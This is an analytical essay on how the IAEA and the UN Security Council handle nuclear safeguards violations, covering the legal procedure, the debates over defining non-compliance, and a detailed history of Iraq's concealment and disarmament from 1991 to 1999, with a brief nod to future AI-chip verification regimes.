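# Responses to IAEA non-compliance findings, from Iraq to North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria

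## How a safeguards violation becomes a finding, and who can act on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. Its founding treaty, the Statute, dates from 1956 and took effect in 1957. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants, compare each state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA calls this system safeguards.

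Most safeguards rest on a second treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It allows only five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which diplomats call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each signatory accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, anywhere under its control, for as long as it remains in the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have older agreements that cover only particular plants and materials.

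The stated aim of INFCIRC/153 is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. That deterrent depends on what other states do after inspectors detect something. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) counts eight states that IAEA staff had reported to the agency's governing body for violations. The governing body formally found that six of them (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) had broken their agreements, but made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt. By Findlay's reckoning, the IAEA has handled more such cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Any future agreement that restricts or monitors AI chips would raise the same problem of what happens after an inspector finds a broken seal.

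### The written procedure, and what happens in practice

Part of one paragraph of the IAEA Statute, Article XII.C, sets out the procedure. Goldschmidt (2009), who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, breaks it into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff (the Secretariat).
2. The Director General transmits the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
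3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. This decision is the finding.
4. The Board calls on the state to put matters right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one after another, and the Statute sets no deadline for the fifth. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not decide to report the finding to the Council until February 2006. Diplomats usually call the fifth step a referral. Findlay dislikes the word because it suggests that the Board hands over the case, when the IAEA keeps inspecting and the Board keeps meeting about the case whatever the Council does.

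None of the eight cases followed this path as written. The evidence now comes from many people besides inspectors, including analysts who work with satellite images and intelligence from member states. They report to the deputy who runs the safeguards department, who judges whether the case is strong enough for the Director General. The Director General then tends to approach the state first, through its ambassador, a letter to a minister or a visit to the capital. Findlay considers this sensible because many discrepancies have innocent causes, and a quiet correction spares both the state and an agency that may have made a mistake. Approaching the state first also gives a guilty state early warning and time to prepare.

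If quiet talks fail, the Director General briefs the Board, often orally at first and then in a series of written reports. Board members usually ask for more inspections before reaching a judgment. They prefer to decide by consensus, a habit known in the agency as the spirit of Vienna, and vote when they cannot reach it. Months or years can pass between the first step and the third.

Article III.B.4 of the Statute also requires the IAEA to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance. Findlay thinks the IAEA could use this route when suspicion is strong but proof is missing, or when a state leaves the NPT as a prelude to building weapons.

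### When inspectors cannot tell

Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, and paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 takes this into account. If the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may make the reports that Article XII.C provides for and impose the penalties listed there. The Board does not need proof that material went into a weapon, so a state can give it grounds for a finding by keeping inspectors out.

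To protect the accused state, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. But the state cannot appeal a finding under paragraph 19 to an arbitrator. Paragraph 22 provides a three-member tribunal with binding powers only for other disputes about a safeguards agreement.

The Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while paragraph 19 says it "may". Findlay takes the difference as a sign of flexibility, a step away from the automatic sequence in the Statute. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, disagrees, and he has better evidence of what the drafters meant. He cites an American review of the negotiations, secret until the 1990s, which records that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act even without a definitive finding of non-compliance. On that reading, "may" widens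 the Board's powers, but the Board must still report any non-compliance it finds.

Carlson would have the Board find diversion for an unknown purpose only if diversion is more likely than not. This standard, the balance of probabilities, is usual in international fact-finding, and ignorance alone would not meet it. If a state has failed to declare material, he would presume that the failure may be part of a diversion plan and leave the state to show otherwise. If a state refuses to cooperate, in his view the Board need not decide whether diversion occurred, because the refusal has already defeated the purpose of the agreement.

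One early episode suggests that a report of this kind can work without a finding. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He stressed that he was not alleging a breach. Findlay recounts that both governments agreed to additional safeguards under considerable political pressure, after which the IAEA could verify the fuel again. Each case involved a single plant under the older, narrower type of agreement, and neither government had promised to forgo weapons, so they had less to lose by conceding than a state with a secret programme to protect.

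The IAEA has two ways to press a state for an answer before reaching a finding. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on the state to take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, and the state must act without delay even if it has started a formal dispute. The IAEA may also request a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, when its information is inadequate. Goldschmidt cites a January 1992 statement by the Director General that this authority extends to sites the state has never declared. The Director General does not need the Board's approval to request a special inspection, although Findlay shows that in practice senior staff first work out which governments would back them.

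Inspectors cannot force their way in, so a special inspection depends on the state's consent. Carlson counts a refusal as non-compliance in its own right, unless the state has a good temporary reason, such as a serious safety problem, and makes an honest effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. A request can therefore produce clear evidence about a government's conduct even when the evidence about a building is ambiguous. The Board can also use its paragraph 18 power together with a special inspection. On Syria, Goldschmidt wanted the Board to demand immediate access and to warn that, if Syria had not complied within 30 days, the Board would use paragraph 18 to ask the Director General for a special inspection.

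### A term without a definition

Everything in Article XII.C depends on whether a state is in "non-compliance", but IAEA members have never agreed what that means. The word does not appear in the NPT or in INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's own glossary defines it as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, which Findlay rightly calls circular.

Specialists define non-compliance differently. Findlay uses the word for any breach, large or small. Carlson reserves it for a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, arguing that only something that serious belongs before the Security Council. Goldschmidt prefers a list of acts, including diverting declared material, failing to declare material, producing it in secret, obstructing inspectors, interfering with their equipment, and building or modifying a plant without telling the IAEA.

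The choice of approach affects which states are found in non-compliance. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and the Board made no finding against either. Both were clearly in non-compliance by Goldschmidt's list. Under Carlson's approach, the Board could consider poor training and weak oversight in the two countries, satisfy itself that nobody had diverted nuclear material, and make no finding.

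Goldschmidt wants a consistent technical standard because states can cite leniency in one case to argue for it in the next. Iran has exploited such inconsistencies, and has claimed that its own referral had no legal basis because the inspectors never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on a single state, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General expressly says otherwise. He thinks staff would be unlikely to respond by moving awkward cases to the annual safeguards report, which is not public, since no official would want to have hidden what later turned out to be the first sign of a weapons programme. He also points out that a finding need not lead to punishment. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and Libya's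 relations with the United States kept improving.

Findlay argues for discretion. He expects any definition of non-compliance to fail in marginal cases, where the evidence is "suspicious but not damning" and the Board would most need a definition. He also argues that the Director General and the Board need room for unforeseen diplomatic and technical solutions, and that a Secretariat required to pronounce verdicts would risk its standing as a neutral technical body.

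The Secretariat has stopped using the word "non-compliance". *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how governments disagreed in 2003 over whether Iran should go to the Security Council, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked his lawyers for advice. They told him that he could choose whether to say "non-compliance", and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. His successors have left the Board to decide whether to use the term.

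In *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009), Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, would allow the Board no discretion. He argued that non-compliance is a technical fact for inspectors to establish and that "shall report" makes reporting mandatory. He is right about reporting, and Carlson and Goldschmidt both accept that a finding must go to the Council. But his claim that inspectors establish non-compliance is hard to reconcile with the Statute, under which the Board acts on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". If the Board has to make the finding, it can also decline to make it. Goldschmidt concedes that it can do so where the circumstances do not warrant a finding.

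So the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about whether the Board should start from a presumption and have to justify its exceptions, or judge each case afresh. Goldschmidt has the stronger argument on precedent, because the next state could abuse silence more easily than a stated reason for sparing an earlier one. His presumption would do much less for enforcement, because a Board majority that did not want to make a finding could still vote against one.

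### Votes and penalties

Three bodies can act against a state that breaks its safeguards agreement: the IAEA Board of Governors, the IAEA General Conference and the UN Security Council. The IAEA Statute sets the voting rules for the first two, and the UN Charter sets them for the Security Council.

| Body | What it can do | Votes it needs |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors (35 states) | Make a finding, demand a remedy, report to the Council, cut off nuclear assistance | A simple majority of those present and voting, with two-thirds of members as a quorum |
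| IAEA General Conference (all members) | Suspend a persistent violator's rights and privileges of membership | Two-thirds of those present and voting, on the Board's recommendation |
| UN Security Council (15 states) | Impose binding duties and sanctions, authorise force | Nine votes, and no vote against from any of the five permanent members |

No member of the Board has a veto, and abstentions do not count against a motion. The 2011 finding on Syria passed with the votes of 17 of the Board's 35 members because only six voted against it, while 11 abstained and one was absent. Russia and China were among the six, and either could have blocked a resolution alone in the Security Council, where they, the United States, Britain and France hold vetoes. It is much easier to get a finding from the Board than a response from the Council, but Findlay adds that even the Board's majorities shrank from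 one contested finding to the next between 1991 and 2011.

The Board's own penalties are weak. If a state does not fully correct its conduct within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail or suspend the nuclear assistance that the IAEA or its members provide, and it can call for the return of materials and equipment. The drafters wrote Article XII.C in the 1950s for projects in which the IAEA would supply the material, so these penalties rely on withdrawing what was supplied. The Board can take little back from a state that built its plant itself or bought the parts from smugglers. The heavier penalty, suspension from membership, can backfire. According to Findlay, the Board has tended to avoid all these measures for fear that the state would leave the IAEA, and perhaps the NPT and its safeguards agreement too. It has reported cases to the Council instead.

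The Council can do far more, but a report from the Board does not oblige it to act. It can ignore the report, issue a non-binding presidential statement, or pass a resolution urging the state to cooperate. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace, it can order every UN member to apply sanctions and can authorise military force. It can also create new duties, such as ordering a state to stop uranium enrichment, which a safeguards agreement allows if the state declares it. Goldschmidt has proposed that the Council fix some consequences in advance, so that they would not have to be negotiated in each crisis.

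Governments do not have to wait for either body. Groups of states have negotiated their own deals with North Korea and Iran and then asked the IAEA to verify them. Individual governments can also impose sanctions or bomb a site without a non-compliance finding.

### Four questions to ask of any response

Findings, resolutions and sanctions are things that other states do. To see whether the accused state did anything differently, one has to ask about its conduct:

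- Did inspectors regain access, including to the disputed places?
- Did the forbidden activity stop?
- Did the nuclear material leave the country, or could inspectors at least account for it?
- How long did the change last?

The answers to these questions often differ. A government can admit inspectors to its declared plants but keep them out of the building that started the dispute. It can also announce a halt while shutting inspectors out, so nobody can confirm it. Material deserves its own question because a state that switches off its machines but keeps its stockpile can resume where it stopped, while one that has shipped the stockpile abroad must start again. Duration also matters, because a freeze of a few years may be worth having even if it eventually collapses.

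The answers to these questions can show what changed but not why. Most of the states concerned faced sanctions, military threats and offers of better relations at the same time, so any claim that one of these caused the change has to be based on the order of events and on what the government stood to gain or lose when it acted.

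## Iraq, 1991–1998: inspection under embargo and threat of force

Other states put more pressure on Iraq than on any later violator, and most of it came before the IAEA had found anything. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. The inspectors who arrived that May could seize documents and blow up buildings, which no safeguards agreement allows. Within three years they had dismantled the nuclear programme and shipped the bomb material abroad. But Iraq kept lying to them, and they spent several more years working out whether anything was left.

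### What the inspectors had missed

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, one of the chief inspectors on the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

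Iraq was learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at several hidden plants. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs a concentration of about 90%. Iraq tried at least five ways of reaching that concentration and spent more than $1 billion, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), a study by an American analyst who took part in the inspections.

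Iraq's most advanced enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine called a calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The United States had declassified much of the technology, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, the amount Albright assumes for one bomb. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the plant was at least a year behind schedule.

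A rival group was developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form to separate its isotopes. German specialists helped the group extensively, but it was still a few years from a working plant.

Inspectors had little chance of catching either effort. Before the war, the IAEA's members had in effect asked it to check that nobody misused the plants it knew about. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, calls finding unknown plants a much harder task. But Iraq had also misused a reactor that the inspectors did visit. It irradiated undeclared fuel there and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it. That was far too little for a weapon, but the work clearly breached Iraq's agreement.

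The IAEA did keep count of one stock of bomb material, 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium that foreign suppliers had provided to Iraq as reactor fuel. In August 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to extract this uranium and build a bomb within six months. By mid-January 1991 engineers had installed the extraction equipment at Tuwaitha and cut the ends off one fuel element. Coalition bombing destroyed the building before they recovered any uranium.

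The IAEA's inspectors later judged that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline, though several thought it could have finished a device by the end of 1991. The safeguarded fuel was therefore Iraq's fastest route to a bomb. Engineers planned to process one fuel element a day. All 175 would have taken almost six months, about as long as the gap between routine inspections, so Iraq might have used up much of the fuel before anyone noticed.

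Military force had already shaped the programme. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraqi scientists had studied enrichment before then, but by Iraq's account its leaders committed to it only after the raid. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an interest in blaming Israel, but the dates fit his account. After losing a reactor that would have been under safeguards, Iraq put its money into plants that it never declared.

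### The terms of the ceasefire

The Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, under Chapter VII. Iraq accepted it within days, and the UN Security Council then confirmed that the formal ceasefire was in effect. The United States and Britain later argued that a serious breach would revive their authority to use force, a reading that other Council members disputed. On nuclear weapons, the resolution laid down a short timetable:

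1. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its bomb-usable material, related equipment and facilities.
2. The IAEA's Director General was to begin inspections immediately.
3. He had 45 days to submit a plan to destroy, remove or disable everything forbidden, and another 45 days to carry it out once the Council approved it.
4. Long-term monitoring would follow, to make sure that Iraq did not start again.

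The resolution also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could name extra sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit and gave them logistical support. Within the IAEA, a new Action Team handled the nuclear work and reported directly to the Director General, Hans Blix. The team started with a leader, three other senior professionals and two clerks, and borrowed inspectors and outside experts for each mission.

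The Security Council would lift its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, once it agreed that Iraq had met all its weapons obligations. This condition had two weaknesses as an incentive. Iraq could not earn partial relief by settling the nuclear question alone, and any permanent member could keep the ban in place with a veto.

The Board of Governors had no part in setting these terms. The Council relied on intelligence from member states and gave the task to Blix personally. Findlay explains that American officials in particular wanted to keep decisions away from the Board, where Iraq then held a seat. The Board nevertheless found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July 1991, a date given by the research organisation Security Council Report, and reported the case to the Council, which was already dealing with it. The vote was 31 to 1, with Iraq against and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining. By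 then Iraq had been under embargo for eleven months and had already admitted to secret enrichment, so the finding can hardly explain why Iraq gave way.

Resolution 707, of 15 August 1991, was one of two further resolutions that filled gaps in the first. It condemned Iraq's concealment and demanded unconditional access and a "full, final and complete" disclosure. It also ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. This suspended Iraq's right to declared peaceful nuclear work, which other NPT members kept.

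The UN Security Council approved the plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715 of 11 October 1991. It also requested a system for tracking other countries' sales of relevant goods to Iraq, and reports at least every six months. Iraq did not formally accept the resolution until November 1993.

### The convoy and the car park

In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any bomb-usable material or related facilities. Its second, nine days later, left out every enrichment and weapons plant.

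The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and quickly found the reactor fuel. During the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel from Tuwaitha to pits in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The team could not prove that Iraq had enriched uranium, because someone had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered debris to hide their use. The team also noticed a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets at Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory.

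The IAEA never issued a report on this mission. Findlay quotes David Kay, who led the second team, as saying that the report would simply have affirmed that the inspectors had seen everything and Iraq had nothing. Kay also said that three UNSCOM experts had to press for caveats.

The inspectors then got a lead from outside intelligence. Experts who had worked on the American wartime calutrons studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. In late June the second team tracked them to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days. By the time they got in, the equipment was gone.

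Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of extracts from IAEA reports.

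Blix flew to Baghdad with a UN delegation and received no immediate answer. On 7 July, while governments were discussing tougher sanctions, Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still insisted that it had complied with the NPT.

The photographs and the pressure came within days of each other, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. But Iraq was already under the same embargo in April, when it denied everything. By July, the inspectors had proof, and Iraq faced worse penalties if it kept lying.

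The next confrontation was over documents from the weapons programme. On 22 September 1991 the sixth inspection team began searching two buildings in central Baghdad after an intelligence tip. One was the headquarters of Petrochemical Project 3, the cover name for the programme, and the team found a large store of documents there. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and held them for about six hours. Iraq later admitted that it had used the time to remove the papers of the group designing the weapon. When the inspectors seized more documents the next day, the Iraqis would not let them leave the car park with the papers. The team stayed there from 24 to 28 September while television broadcast the standoff worldwide.

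The inspectors still left with a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives compress a nuclear core. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on nuclear weapons. A week later it conceded that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that work, though it still called the site a materials research centre.

### Destroying the plants and removing the fuel

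Iraq tried to persuade the IAEA to spare Al Atheer, and the agency held four days of technical talks in Vienna in March 1992 at Iraq's request. The inspectors remained convinced that Iraq had designed the core of the site for making weapons. On 25 March, the IAEA told Iraq that it would destroy the relevant buildings and equipment, with demolition due to begin in early April.

Routine inspectors could not have ordered the demolition, because under a safeguards agreement a disputed building stays standing while its purpose is in question. Resolution 687 let the IAEA act on its own technical judgment, so Iraq could not keep the building by prolonging the argument. Iraq did not admit the site's real purpose until 1995, three years after the demolition.

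Iraqi workers often helped with the destruction. Inspectors cut up the calutron magnets with a special tool the workers had designed. Thorne describes deception on an unimaginable scale, followed by complete cooperation once senior officials decided to end a particular lie. Most of the work was done by November 1992. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), an overview of the whole campaign, records more than 50,000 square metres of floor space destroyed with explosives. The inspectors also destroyed or disabled over 1,900 items of equipment and 600 tonnes of special alloys.

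Removing the reactor fuel took longer. The fresh and lightly irradiated fuel left Iraq in three shipments between November 1991 and June 1992. The more radioactive fuel needed specialist contractors and left in two shipments between December 1993 and February 1994. By then the IAEA had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium that Iraq had planned to use in its crash programme.

Removing the fuel was the most durable gain of the operation. A government can rebuild workshops and rehire engineers, but to replace the fuel Iraq would have had to complete an enrichment plant or find a foreign seller. Inspectors needed far less help from Iraq to remove the fuel than to reconstruct the history of the programme, because they had known about the fuel before the war and Iraq had shown them where it was. Albright suspects, however, that Iraq had moved the fuel as part of a postwar attempt to revive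 the crash programme, and that the inspections stopped this attempt.

### The defection and the secret destruction

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had headed the ministry that ran Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq immediately began to reveal what it had held back, presumably because it expected Kamel to talk. It handed over a cache of documents from a farm that it said belonged to his family, and claimed that he had hidden them without the government's knowledge. According to Albright, the handover included more than 500,000 pages, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges.

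The IAEA then learned about the crash programme for the first time. It also learned that Iraq had been much further along in developing explosive components than it had admitted. The main discoveries had come about in very different ways:

| Part of the programme | How the inspectors learned of it |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic enrichment | They photographed the convoy in June 1991, and Iraq declared the work in July |
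| Bomb design | They seized documents in September 1991, and Iraq supplied more after August 1995 |
| Foreign help for the centrifuges | Iraq named its sources after high-level talks in August to October 1993 |
| Laser enrichment | Other states told the IAEA in 1994, and Iraq admitted it after four days of denials |
| Crash programme and centrifuge headquarters | Iraq disclosed them after Kamel defected in August 1995 |

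When inspectors already had evidence of an activity, Iraq usually admitted to it within weeks and let them destroy what they had found. It did not disclose activities for which they had no evidence. By early 1997 the embargo had cost Iraq more than $100 billion in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). The embargo penalised Iraq for suspected concealment but gave inspectors no information about where to look, and four years of lost revenue did not bring the crash programme to light. The defection of one well-informed official exposed it almost at once.

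The embargo physically held back Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had bought a machine in Europe for making carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors, but it got only as far as Jordan, which refused to send it on because of the embargo. This effect did not depend on Iraq's leaders changing their minds, and the embargo had begun to slow the centrifuge work even before the 1991 war.

Iraq had also been destroying equipment in secret. In early 1991 it handed nuclear equipment to the Special Guard, a security force, to hide or destroy. It later recovered about 70% of the listed items and showed them to inspectors. In April and May 1991 it destroyed part of a 100-tonne stock of special steel it had bought for centrifuges. UNSCOM pointed out in an April report to the UN Security Council (1997) that destruction without international supervision would have broken Resolution 687.

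The secrecy caused years of extra work. In 1996 and 1997 the IAEA dug up burial sites to check Iraq's story and found that Iraq had destroyed most of the items, as it claimed. But one site held many valuable centrifuge valves in almost new condition, another held much less than Iraq had declared, and a third held a few calutron parts that Iraq had never declared. Iraq's account was broadly true, but these discrepancies justified further searching.

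Coercion had therefore changed what Iraq possessed much more than what it was willing to disclose. Iraq had secretly destroyed evidence, including some of its equipment, and so got no credit for giving that equipment up. Its claim that Kamel had acted alone was also hard to believe. In May 1997 Iraqi officials described a government committee formed in June 1991 to minimise the effects of the NPT violation, but they later denied that any such body had been established. In a letter that the UN Security Council (1997) circulated, the IAEA replied that the Iraqis themselves had brought up the committee.

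### The cost to civilians and the use of inspectors as spies

The embargo did great harm to ordinary Iraqis. Food and medicine were exempt, but without oil revenue the country struggled to import them or to repair its bombed water and power systems. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil for humanitarian purposes, but Iraq refused the terms. It accepted a larger scheme, known as oil-for-food, only in 1996. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq used part of the money for food and other civilian supplies.

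The number of children who died because of the embargo remains disputed. A 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, suggested that deaths among under-fives in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued. Many people took this figure as a count of children killed by sanctions, although it also included the effects of the war and of the government's choices.

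Surveys carried out after Saddam's fall found no comparable rise in child deaths. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2017, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that his government had rigged the 1999 survey to discredit the embargo. Their case is strong because several later surveys agree with one another, and the half-million figure can no longer be treated as an established death toll. The embargo still impoverished a population that had no say in its government's weapons policy, and the belief that it was killing children on a huge scale weakened support for it abroad.

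The inspectors' reputation for neutrality also suffered. They had depended on national intelligence services from the start, when satellite pictures helped them track the calutron magnets. From 1996 UNSCOM also investigated how Iraq hid evidence, which meant studying the security services that guarded both the weapons files and Saddam. UNSCOM teams intercepted Iraqi radio traffic, and foreign intelligence services helped to interpret it. The intercepts could help in planning air strikes as well as in finding hidden documents.

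In early 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had been complaining about American influence for years. Hamdoon (1997), in *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, passed on a protest from Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, about Americans in UNSCOM and others who carried out American policy. Iraq had plenty of reasons to obstruct inspectors even if none of them were spying. But the later reports gave substance to a complaint that other governments had been able to dismiss as an excuse, and they helped destroy UNSCOM's remaining support in the Council.

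### The breakdown of 1997–1998

By October 1997 the nuclear inspectors had largely finished their work. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon, had made more than a few grams of bomb-usable material, or could still produce such material in useful amounts. It found no significant conflict between Iraq's latest declaration and the agency's own understanding of the programme. But it could not rule out a small hidden facility, and it said that how much uncertainty to accept was a political judgment.

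The IAEA's judgment of Iraq's nuclear disarmament was now tied to the oil embargo. Findlay recounts that American and British ambassadors, fearing too positive a report, told Blix to stick to the facts and leave conclusions to the Council. An American official went to Vienna several times to contest every issue that the head of the Action Team wanted to close. France, Russia and China pressed the IAEA to stop investigating the past and confine itself to monitoring. Blix privately suggested that the Council declare the nuclear goals met. The United States did not want to strengthen the argument for lifting sanctions, and the Council never made the declaration.

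Iraq argued that it had already done enough. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), its National Monitoring Directorate cited 573 inspections by 34 IAEA teams. Even if the Council had accepted the argument, the embargo would have continued, because UNSCOM still had open questions about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In March 1997 the American secretary of state also rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq could reasonably conclude that more cooperation would not bring sanctions relief.

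That does not explain Iraq's deception in the early years, when it was still hiding real equipment. American officials had linked sanctions to Saddam's removal as early as May 1991, so Iraq may never have believed that compliance would end the embargo. It may also have hoped to keep its programme and outlast the embargo. Either way, by 1997 the promise of oil sales gave the inspectors very little leverage.

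At the end of October 1997 Iraq demanded that the Americans in UNSCOM leave, and inspections stopped for 23 days. Russian mediation brought the inspectors back on 21 November. The United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997) reported that the IAEA had needed more than 40 inspections to restore the technical basis for its monitoring. In February 1998, as American forces gathered in the Gulf, the UN Secretary-General negotiated access to Saddam's palaces. In August Iraq stopped cooperating with new disarmament inspections, and at the end of October it halted UNSCOM's monitoring as well. In mid-November it agreed to cooperate again, under threat of imminent American air strikes.

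Threats of force now secured only weeks or months of access. In mid-December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, while the IAEA reported the same week that Iraq had provided the cooperation needed for the agency's recent work. UNSCOM decided to withdraw all its staff. The IAEA relied on UNSCOM's logistics and expected military action, so it withdrew its own inspectors on 16 December, according to an IAEA statement published by the Acronym Institute.

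That night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on about 100 targets, including missile plants, air defences and the headquarters of the security services that protected Saddam. The bombing may have damaged Iraq's missile industry, but Iraq refused to readmit the weapons inspectors, and they did not return until November 2002.

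## Iraq, 1998–2004: disarmed but not believed

When the weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the country had no nuclear weapons programme and no bomb-usable material. It did not restart the programme over the next four years. The United States and Britain still invaded in March 2003, largely because they believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had kept chemical and biological weapons.

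### Four years without weapons inspectors

After the Desert Fox air strikes, the IAEA could visit Iraq only once a year, under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement, to check the low-grade uranium stored near Tuwaitha. These visits did not entitle it to inspect other sites. According to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), American analysts had few sources inside the country and lacked what Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for Iraq's weapons, called "ground truth".

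Some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons work in these years. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, has studied captured government records and the private papers of Iraqi officials. She said in a lecture that superiors rejected the scientists' proposals because the work would violate UN resolutions (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023). Saddam and his ministers also kept asking their subordinates to confirm that no programme was running. She thinks it more likely that they asked because they could not keep track of their own scientists than because Saddam wanted a programme.

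### Resolution 1284: a doubtful promise of relief

The Security Council tried to get inspectors back into Iraq with Resolution 1284, which it adopted on 17 December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, came out of retirement to run it. UNMOVIC's staff were international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. This partly addressed Iraq's complaint about spies.

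The resolution also set out a route to sanctions relief:

1. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would list the key disarmament tasks that remained.
2. They would tell the Council when their monitoring system was fully operational.
3. Iraq would then have to cooperate "in all respects" for 120 days and make progress on the tasks.
4. The Council intended to suspend most restrictions on civilian trade for 120 days at a time.
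5. If either agency reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Security Council had left "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" undefined. Any permanent member could also veto each 120-day extension of sanctions relief, so one bad report could end the relief.

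Security Council members saw the problem at the time. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) reports that China's representative asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could not see light at the end of the tunnel. France's representative called the criteria for lifting sanctions ambiguous. The American representative replied that Iraq's history of "cheat and retreat" meant it could expect no benefit of the doubt.

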